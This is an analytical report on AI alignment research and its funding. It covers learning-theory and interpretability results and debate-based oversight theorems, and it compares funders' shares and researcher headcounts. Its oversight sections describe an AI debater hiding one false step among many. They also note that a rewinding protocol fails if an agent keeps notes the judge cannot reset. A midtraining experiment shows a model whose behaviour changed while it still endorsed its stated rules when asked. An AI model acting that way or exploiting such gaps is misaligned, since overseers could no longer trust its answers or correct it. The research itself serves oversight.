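Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, hasn't said what result would lead it to fund agent foundations. The closest it has come is the high bar it set for moonshots in 2025, which included a strong track record, something few people living on short grants can show.

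The researchers are no more specific. Dovetail's founder is open to the argument that aiming for papers would produce more results. Kosoy's appeal lists three ways hiring could fail: finding nobody suitable, hiring someone who lacks the skill, or choosing a research direction that doesn't work out. None of these would count against the agenda as a whole.

A theorem about agents that predicted something measurable in a trained system could change minds on both sides. Dovetail expects its theorems to apply to machine-learning systems, though its own work involves no machine learning. Researchers could start with the result about world models. They could give a trained agent pairs of goals like those about the door, reconstruct its environment from its choices, and compare the reconstruction with the real environment. A funder could judge that comparison without following the proof.

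## What results has the funded research produced?

Timaeus and Simplex, two of the theory organisations founded since 2023, have each tested whether trained networks behave as an existing mathematical theory predicts. Researchers at UK AISI have helped to prove a theorem about supervising stronger systems, and teams with Alignment Project grants have begun to publish.

### Why learning might favour simple solutions

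Timaeus relies on singular learning theory, which owes most to the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. The theory describes an idealised learner that gives some probability to every possible setting of a network, then shifts that probability towards settings that fit the data. The region of settings with the lowest "free energy", *F*, ends up with the most probability. After many examples,

*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

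Here *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region, and *λ* is the learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. Each extra unit of *F* makes a region about 2.7 times less probable. The formula leaves out some smaller terms.

The two models described earlier, with losses of *w*² and *w*⁴ and coefficients of ½ and ¼, can both reach zero loss, so only the second term of the formula differs between them. After *n* examples, the flatter *w*⁴ solution is more probable by a factor of *n*<sup>1/4</sup>, which is about 32 for a million examples. The terms left out of the formula can change such a ratio, but they barely matter here.

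Now suppose the steeper solution also fits slightly better, with a loss that is lower by 0.0001 per example.

| Examples | Odds if the losses are equal | Odds if the steeper solution fits better |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 to 1 for the flatter | 3.7 to 1 for the flatter |
| 100,000 | 18 to 1 for the flatter | About 1,200 to 1 for the steeper |
| 1,000,000 | 32 to 1 for the flatter | Overwhelming for the steeper |

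The learner uses the simple solution for about the first 25,000 examples, then quickly switches to the more accurate one. This is why Timaeus expected real networks to develop in stages.

### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such stages in a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It had about 3 million parameters and was trained on ordinary text. They estimated the learning coefficient throughout training and drew a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off. This divided training into five stages, and they examined what the network learned in each.

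| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The network learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use word order and learned common phrases |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Parts of it began to attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | It learned to continue patterns from earlier in the same text |
| 5 | After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

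By the end of stage 4, a network could predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appeared after processing "Ada Lovelace" once. Interpretability researchers already knew about this ability and which parts of a network produce it.

The match is impressive because the boundaries came from a single number that contains no information about language. Further training runs gave similar boundaries. But the researchers chose what to measure within each stage, and they didn't predict what the network would learn. They acknowledged they hadn't shown that changes in the coefficient cause changes in ability. The coefficient fell in stage 3, whereas the usual account of the theory, as in the table of odds, describes moves towards more complex solutions. It also fell in two stages of a second, smaller network, which was getting worse at handling unusual inputs. Hoogland and colleagues said that fully explaining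 these falls was an open problem.

According to the acknowledgements, one author had support from Lightspeed Grants, two did part of the work on an AI Futures Fellowship, and another had private sponsors before working at Timaeus. Google provided computing resources.

Later studies used larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that, in the public Pythia family of language models, estimates of the coefficient closely track how far a model can be compressed. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes a related method that groups inputs by how a model's parts respond to small disturbances. In a model with 70 million settings, half of the groups matched features that a standard interpretability tool had found. The other half could be new discoveries or noise. The groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion settings. Other researchers have applied the coefficient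 to "grokking", in which a network generalises long after memorising its training data, as in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026).

The main theoretical reservation is that the formula is exact for the idealised learner but doesn't directly describe how companies train networks. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, makes this point and calls the evidence on developmental stages preliminary. Another limit matters more for alignment: developers could use a change in the coefficient to detect that a model had reorganised itself during training, but not to determine whether the new version was less honest.

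### A shape that theorists predicted in advance

Simplex made a more specific prediction. In the earlier example of a source that repeats 0, 1 and a coin toss, a reader who sees 0 then 1 knows that the coin toss comes next. A reader who sees 1 then 0 knows that the next symbol is not the toss, but can't tell whether it is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 1, but their different beliefs about the source lead to different predictions later on.

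A network trained only to predict the next symbol might store just the 50% prediction. Simplex's theory implies that it should store its whole belief about the hidden position, because it will need the extra information for later predictions. With three hidden positions, researchers can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one position.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on a source for which the calculated beliefs form a fractal. They trained a small transformer on the source's output, recorded 64 internal numbers for each input, and looked for a linear formula that would turn those numbers into the calculated beliefs. The fractal appeared and became sharper during training. It also appeared when they fitted the formula to a fifth of the data and checked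 it on the rest. The fractal vanished when they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs.

This test could not show whether the network stored beliefs or only next-symbol probabilities, because for that source the two contain the same information. The researchers therefore used another source, which prints two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give identical next-symbol probabilities. A network that stored only those probabilities would have stored these beliefs in the same place. Instead, the distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.31 for next-symbol probabilities. The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the network's layers, because the beliefs were spread across them.

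These networks were tiny, and their sources had three to five hidden states. The work showed that the information was present in the networks, but not that they used it. The paper lists PIBBSS, Shai's first backer, among his affiliations.

### From toy networks to public language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They did no training, but gave each of six public language models 20,000 symbols from a hidden source and left it to infer the pattern. They designed 30 of the 40 sources for the study, so the models were unlikely to have seen those 30 before.

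The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then settled. The main model typically predicted about as well as a predictor that knew the source and remembered the last three to five symbols. The beliefs could be read from the models' internal numbers with an *R*² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. The team then changed those numbers at the last ten positions to encode a different belief. The models' predictions shifted towards what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief didn't move them towards that target. This is much better evidence that the models use the beliefs than a good fit alone.

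The team reported several limitations. It had picked sources that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for other sources. The smallest model often did no better than a predictor that looked only at the previous symbol. Text with only short-range patterns produced surprisingly good fits for most types of source, which suggests that part of the *R*² comes from the method. Changing a belief usually changes the next-symbol probabilities, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the two effects.

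Sources that print two or three symbols are also much simpler than English. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar shapes in a public model with 9 billion parameters. The search found 13 candidates, but only three or four passed each of the main statistical tests, and the paper describes the evidence as preliminary. Alignment researchers would eventually want to read a model's beliefs about something that matters, such as whether it is being tested, but nobody can calculate the correct answer in advance, the way Simplex could for its sources.

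This paper is also an early product of the Alignment Project. Its acknowledgements list an OpenAI-funded grant called "A Principled Science of Interpretability", so outsiders can trace at least this part of OpenAI's contribution. They also list the Astera Institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### A debate that a liar can't stall

The best-known theoretical result from UK AISI's alignment work came from its own staff, not from a grant. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed new rules for debates between two AI systems. Geoffrey Irving worked on it while at UK AISI, and his two original co-authors were at Google DeepMind.

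The research aimed to solve a problem that Beth Barnes had found, in which a liar hides one false step among many. For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A liar who claims that it is prime can split all the candidates for its smaller factor into ten groups and assert that each group contains no factor. The liar and the honest system both know that one of these assertions is false, but neither can tell which. Under the older rules, the honest system had to choose a group to challenge. It would usually choose wrongly, and the liar could then divide that group in the same way.

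In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument. This worked, but it lost the main advantage of debate, which is that a judge has to examine only a small part of the argument.

Under the 2025 rules, one system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim up in turn. At the end, a person judges one small claim. The prover earns points for correctly identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities, and also if the estimator starts out agreeing with its answer.

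In the example, the estimator can say that the number is almost certainly not prime and that each group has a 90% chance of containing no factor. The liar has no better information, so it can't reliably exploit either estimate. The estimator no longer has to find the lie, as long as it is honest about its uncertainty.

### What the theorem assumes

Under the theorem, an honest prover with a suitable argument can earn at least a certain average score, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator with moderately more computing power can limit the prover's average score to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The prover therefore has to answer truthfully to earn the full score.

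A suitable argument has to meet two conditions. The prover must know the answer to every smaller claim, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims can't overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the instability, written *ρ*, is 4. In a proof whose 1,000 steps must all be right, each step could have only a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong and it could still be certain that one of them is, so *ρ* is 1,000.

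An honest prover is guaranteed an average score of only 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of rounds. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/256, while a prover that is right 60% of the time can score at most about 0.6/256. Because this gap is small, a developer would need many debates to train on it. The number needed scales with 4³ = 64, rather than the 10³ = 1,000 it would be if an honest system had to choose at random among ten claims in each round.

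When an argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it even if it is correct. The rules therefore reject some true claims, but they don't reward false ones, which is the safer kind of error. The researchers suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for questions that rest on many pieces of evidence. However, stable arguments often rely on many claims, and the theorem's limit on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a round.

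The theorem also assumes that the final human judgement is correct and that training finds the strategies the mathematics describes. It holds on average, so a single debate may still reward the wrong answer. The researchers reported no experiments with language models, but they listed which features experimenters should try first.

An early preprint of the proof contained an error in the main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen at Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas, found and fixed the error and became co-authors. According to the July 2026 version, Scott Aaronson's Coefficient Giving grant supports Li. The correction shows that outsiders with the right training can check alignment theory, but also that a mistaken theorem can circulate before they do.

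### Can a judge manage without an honest rival?

In *How to Avoid Debate*, the complexity theorists Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) accept the goal of debate but object that it assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. A developer who distrusts all its models can't rely on that assumption. The paper shows that a judge can instead question a single untrusted system, provided that its answer would still hold if a small share of the facts or human judgements behind it were wrong.

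For example, suppose an answer rests on a million small judgements and would stay the same even if up to 5% of them were wrong. If the system's answer is false, more than 5% of the judgements it reports must be false. A person who checks 60 at random will catch at least one false judgement about 95% of the time. This tolerance for error resembles stability, so both lines of work have trouble with arguments that depend on a single step.

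*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check an AI system's answers with less work. The judge saves a copy of the system's state and asks each question from that copy, so the system can't adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. In a small test based on recognising handwritten digits, the judge consulted a reference classifier about 76 times, where a direct calculation would have needed up to 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset, which would be a serious problem for AI agents with access to files or the internet.

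*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses the 2024 rules. Researchers outside UK AISI have thus taken up its questions and begun to propose competing answers, which has happened less with most of the theory described earlier.

### An experiment on hidden motives

The Alignment Project has also funded experiments on current methods. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studies a technique that trains a model on large numbers of documents about how it should behave before the usual fine-tuning on examples. Most of the team works at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, and Coefficient Giving also funded the work.

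In one experiment, a model had the invented job of choosing ships for trading voyages. One version read documents about a charter of fair rules, and another read documents about maximising profit. Both then learned from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the examples couldn't show which motive was intended. On new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

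The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who relied on asking it would have missed the change.

The documents also only partly made up for missing examples. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, against 19% without the documents. The experiment used fictional tasks and simplified training, and the team warned that AI companies may use the technique differently. It is still a concrete instance of the inductive-bias problem, and a theory that predicted the fall from 90% to 13% in advance would be a strong result.

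### Would the results have come anyway?

In some cases, dates give a rough idea of which results the grants paid for. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced the estimation method Timaeus uses, appeared in the month Manifund's regrantors gave the organisation its first funding. Daniel Murfet, a co-founder of Timaeus, co-wrote it while holding a university post. The grants can't have paid for the method, but they probably explain why a team was applying it to language models within months.

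The case for dedicated funding is stronger for Simplex. The theory it uses was more than 20 years old in 2024, and PIBBSS paid Shai, a neuroscientist, while he worked on transformers. One of the first follow-up studies, on a different kind of network, came from a hackathon that Simplex and PIBBSS had helped to host. This suggests that few people outside that circle were working on the question, though someone else might have had the same idea.

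Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, and Google DeepMind employed researchers who worked on it, so some version of the theorem would probably have appeared without UK AISI. Several groups were also already publishing on Baines's subject, although companies that use a technique have less reason to look for its failures. By contrast, HASH might never have built its models of pharmaceutical supply chains without its contract from ARIA, but this commissioned work served the programme's plan rather than testing a new idea.

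Funders' own records would give better evidence than dates. As suggested for PIBBSS, UK AISI could compare funded teams with unsuccessful applicants. In two years it could ask all 101 teams shortlisted for the Alignment Project, including the 41 it turned down, whether they had done the proposed work. If 75% of the funded teams had done it, and 30% of the others had done it without the grant, the grants would have made the difference for at most about 45 in every 100 funded projects. The true figure would probably be lower, because the winners had stronger proposals and some could have found money elsewhere.

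Such a survey would miss later or smaller projects and count a trivial paper the same as an important one. It would also be hard to credit a single funder for papers such as Simplex's, which list four. But the survey would cost little, and UK AISI already knows whom to ask.

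## Has alignment research become less concentrated?

AI safety as a whole probably depends less on its largest funder than it did in 2025, and its researchers work at a slightly wider range of institutions. Alignment theory has become more concentrated. Its funding has grown about fivefold, but most of the new money comes from one funder and goes to one institute. It is unclear from headcounts whether the share of researchers who do theory has risen or fallen.

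The simplest measure of concentration is the largest share, such as the percentage of money that comes from the biggest funder, but it ignores how the rest is divided. The "effective number" of funders takes every share into account. It is 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares. Four funders who each give 25% have an effective number of 4. If one gives 70% and the other three give 10% each, the effective number is 1 / (0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9, so the money is about as concentrated as if two equal funders had supplied it. The same calculation works for institutions.

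### Who funds AI safety

The most complete list of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. It covers all of AI safety, including policy work and training, and many of its figures are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
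| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not listed | $10m |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | $1.2m | $4m |
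| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** |
| **Effective number of funders** | **1.8** | **3.0** |

Coefficient Giving more than doubles its giving, but its share falls because the other funders' total rises from $157 million to $852 million. More than half of that increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, which moves most of its money through recommendations to wealthy donors.

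Both figures are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had published no list of them by 1 November. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had instead estimated about $354 million for the year by doubling the six-month increase in total AI safety giving shown on Longview's website, from $89 million to $266 million.

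Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is also uncertain. The funder planned to allocate that amount to all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Its public lists for the two relevant funds showed $287 million so far in 2026, but omitted $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). If all three count towards 2026, the traceable total is about $527 million.

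| Assumption about 2026 | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|
| Every funder gives what Manifund expects | 54% |
| Dustin Moskovitz's gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons count as Coefficient Giving's | 56% |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 62% |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing and Longview gives only $60m again | 68% |
| Coefficient Giving gives only the traceable $527m | 38% |

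Coefficient Giving's share is below 72% in every row, but it has barely changed in one of them. The 2025 figure also omits some funding. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, said it had deployed over $30 million in its first 18 months. If all of that was deployed in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share that year was 69%. Manifund's table also excludes government funding, and adding a year of ARIA's spending on Safeguarded AI, about $23 million, would have a similar effect.

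The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) main round grew from $34 million in 2025 to $63 million in 2026. Jaan Tallinn paid for the whole 2025 round and about $34 million of the 2026 one. Nearly all the growth came from Dustin Moskovitz, who was already one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors. SFF now has two donors instead of one, but the field didn't gain a new donor.

Decisions about small grants have spread out more than the sources of funding have. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them that year. They were worth $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each on average. Coefficient Giving's two lists showed 88 grants for 2026. BlueDot can back people whom Coefficient Giving would never consider individually, but in 2025 Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years.

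The July edition noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field. Since then Manifund has added Astralis and the fund of Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who committed €50 million over three to seven years. Together they make up only about 6% of the money expected in 2026.

### Where the money for theory comes from

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. Manifund's figure for 2025 is $409 million, but the 34-fold difference doesn't measure growth, because Transformer counted only one kind of technical work and Manifund counted everything from lobbying to university courses. Transformer's estimate is also not an independent baseline for judging Open Philanthropy's dominance, since the publication disclosed that Open Philanthropy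 was its main funder.

An unknown share of that $12 million went to theory. A rough estimate of theory funding since then has to spread each grant over the years it covers, or a single large award will make one year look exceptional. The table compares 2025 with 2027, when Resolution and MAISI should both be running.

| Source | Sum and period | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, theory teams | Up to £3.5m a year | $4.7m | $4.7m |
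| SFF, agent foundations | $1.8m a year | $1.8m | $1.8m |
| Coefficient Giving, Timaeus | $1.6m over one year | $1.6m | None |
| Coefficient Giving, Scott Aaronson | $1.65m over three years | $0.6m | $0.6m |
| Alignment Project, theory half | $18m over two years | None | $9.0m |
| Coefficient Giving, MAISI | $10m over two years | None | $5.0m |
| Coefficient Giving, Resolution | $108m over four years | None | $27.0m |
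| **Total** | | **$8.7m** | **$48.1m** |

Several entries are assumptions, because nobody has published how long the Resolution and MAISI grants will last or how much of the Alignment Project's £27 million went to theory. The table also assumes that ARIA and SFF will spend as much in 2027 as they did earlier, and it leaves out small sources such as the Cooperative AI Foundation. It includes only Resolution's unconditional money and counts all of it as theory, although Resolution will also run experiments.

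On these assumptions, theory's funding in 2027 would be more than five times its 2025 level and four times what Open Philanthropy gave to all technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Theory's share of AI safety money would change much less, from about 1.5% in 2025 to 2.6% in 2027 if the total stayed at Manifund's 2026 figure. If the total grew by another 70%, the share would be back at 1.5%, even with nearly $40 million more for theory.

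Theory money also becomes more concentrated by funder. Coefficient Giving supplies 25% of it in the 2025 column and 68% in the 2027 column, and the effective number of funders falls from 2.5 to 2.0. ARIA was the largest source in 2025, with 54%. The 2027 column assumes that Resolution spends its $108 million over four years. Coefficient Giving's share would be 60% if Resolution spent that money over six years, and 79% if it received the full $160 million and spent it in three. Resolution alone would have roughly half to three-quarters of the field's theory money.

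This is close to the hypothetical field at the start, in which a new foundation gave all its money to a single theory institute. Researchers pursuing an approach that Resolution's directors consider unpromising may now find it harder to get funding than one would expect from the totals, although the grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund others.

Agent foundations research depends on a different funder but is just as vulnerable to losing it. In September 2026 SFF recommended another grant to John Wentworth, who had received $258,000 the year before. On 3 October it withdrew the recommendation, saying it objected to public statements it had learned of after the announcement. Few other funders support work like his, so losing one can end a project.

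Some new funding sources are open to theorists, but they are far smaller. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for work on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants. It has also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Iliad, the group behind the theory conference, now funds foundational alignment research by people outside universities, but it doesn't publish the size of its grants.

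### Has the share of theorists changed?

Headcounts might show a different pattern from funding, because staffing changes more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an update of McAleese's earlier count, puts the number of full-time technical safety staff at about 600, twice the 2022 figure. Its list of organisations gives each one's size, field and founding date, which allows a rough comparison with 2023.

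| Who counts as a theorist | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of agent-foundations groups and the Alignment Research Center | 22 of 522 (4%) | 12 of 604 (2%) |
| The same, plus Timaeus, Simplex, ARIA and Vincent Conitzer's laboratory | 38 of 522 (7%) | 31 of 604 (5%) |
| The same, plus two people for each of ARIA's 22 theory teams | 38 of 522 (7%) | 75 of 648 (12%) |

Theory shrinks in the first row, almost entirely because MIRI closed its technical team, which is listed as 10 people. The list omits team members who continued independently. Vanessa Kosoy's group has two people in the 2025 list, the same as the 2023 estimate for her agenda.

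Theory grows in the last row. The list counts one person at ARIA, presumably the programme director, although its theory programme, the largest in the field, was funding 22 teams at universities and elsewhere. The figure of two people per team is a guess, but even one per team would raise theory's share in 2025 to about 8%.

The last row probably overstates the growth, though, because the list also omits many academics who run experiments. One reader pointed out that the author's revisions had consistently raised the counts for earlier years, so the current count could be 50–100% too low. If all the missing people were experimenters, 75 theorists would make up only 6–8% of the field, about the same as in 2023.

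The author also applied each organisation's current size to every year since its founding, and agreed with a reader that this made the early figures too high. A group that grew from four people in 2023 to eight in 2025 counts as eight in both years. The comparison therefore reflects groups that opened or closed, but not those that grew. On this evidence, theory's share of researchers could have halved or risen by more than half.

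Counts of published work suggest that experiments still dominated alignment research, at least in 2025. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the year's papers and posts by research agenda. It lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, the family of interpretability methods that includes sparse autoencoders, compared with 32 in total for the three agendas closest to Timaeus, Simplex and Safeguarded AI (14, 13 and 5 respectively). Many of these 32 are experiments too.

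Counting outputs favours experiments, because they yield papers sooner than theorems do. Arb Research also spent only about two hours on each entry, and it says the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". The review is therefore more likely to miss a half-formed definition on a forum than a paper with a benchmark score. Its staffing estimates, such as 10 to 100 people for guaranteed-safe AI (the approach behind ARIA's programme), are too broad to show a trend. The review also received funding from Coefficient Giving.

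### Where researchers work

Institutions look less concentrated than funders. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 67 organisations active in 2025. The largest, UK AISI, had about 50 technical staff, or 8% of the total, followed by Anthropic with 40. The effective number of institutions was about 31, compared with about 26 for the organisations that existed in 2023, using current sizes for both years.

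New organisations haven't always used new methods. Those founded in 2024 or 2025 employed 107 people, more than half of whom worked on interpretability, including 29 at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce. Simplex, with two people, was the only one of these interpretability organisations to start from an established mathematical theory. Another ten of the 107 worked at LawZero, which has an unusual research plan but isn't mainly a theory group.

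Estimates of how much research is done inside AI companies vary widely with the definition used. The headcount includes 90 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, or 15% of the field. The author inferred these numbers largely from the companies' published work, and several readers thought them too low. One reader estimated that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the list.

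Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on adjusting the behaviour of models after their initial training. Adding 500 of them to the headcount raises the companies' share to 53%. If five companies each employed 100 of these people, the effective number of institutions would fall from 31 to 15.

It is debatable whether these people belong in the count. They train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which fits a broad definition of alignment, but much of this work is also ordinary product development that a company would do even if nobody worried about more capable systems. Safety teams, a narrower category, make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies that Arb Research compares. Their work is overwhelmingly experimental, so counting more company staff makes the field look more concentrated by method as well as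 by institution.

If Resolution reaches 60 people by mid-2028 and the field keeps growing at 21% a year, the rate in the headcount, it would employ about 6% of roughly 1,000 technical researchers. That is a modest share of the field, but more people than all the theory groups in the second row of the headcount table combined. Some of its staff came from UK AISI and Timaeus, so part of its growth is a transfer from existing organisations. The merger with Timaeus also reduced the number of independent theory organisations by one.

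In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which seeks founders for new AI safety organisations and offers funding of $200,000 to more than $200 million. If it succeeds, researchers will have more employers to choose from but will depend more on one funder.

### How the counts could mislead

The bulletin's table can count the same dollar twice when one fund gives through another, but this has little effect on the total. Coefficient Giving partly funds BlueDot's grants, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants on Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if all of this money and Moskovitz's gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons were counted twice, the duplicates would come to about $50 million, less than 3% of the 2026 total.

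What counts as theory makes a much larger difference. Timaeus appears under interpretability in the headcount's own categories but under theory in the funding table. Resolution will spend part of its money on processors, AI systems and experiments. If only half of its grant paid for theory, total theory funding in 2027 would drop from $48 million to about $35 million, and Coefficient Giving's share from 68% to 55%. The total would still be about four times its 2025 level.

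Better data won't necessarily fix the problem of labels. Manifund's Trace, a database that covers more than 800 funders, is the natural place to measure each method's share over time, but Manifund (2026) warns that AI did most of the sorting by cause and may have made mistakes. *Announcing Trace* gave the database's total as $2.8 billion at its launch in August 2026. By November the total was $3.5 billion, but much of the rise probably came from adding records of earlier grants, so comparing the two totals could overstate growth in funding.

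Companies don't publish what they spend on alignment, and the missing amount could exceed all the errors in the donor figures. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, the 500 people who work on model behaviour would cost $250 million, or 44% of the donor total for 2025, before any computing. Gifts in kind are also hard to value. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to safety and security research in Britain. The bulletin's table excludes this gift, and Nvidia's list prices may be far above what the gift costs the company.

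Finally, researchers receive less than funders announce. ARIA's £59 million still appears in comparisons of safety funding, although ARIA has since redirected part of it. UK AISI withdrew the Alignment Project's second round after it had been public for months. Jed McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund, that money seems not to have materialised, and the pledge is no longer on the fund's website.
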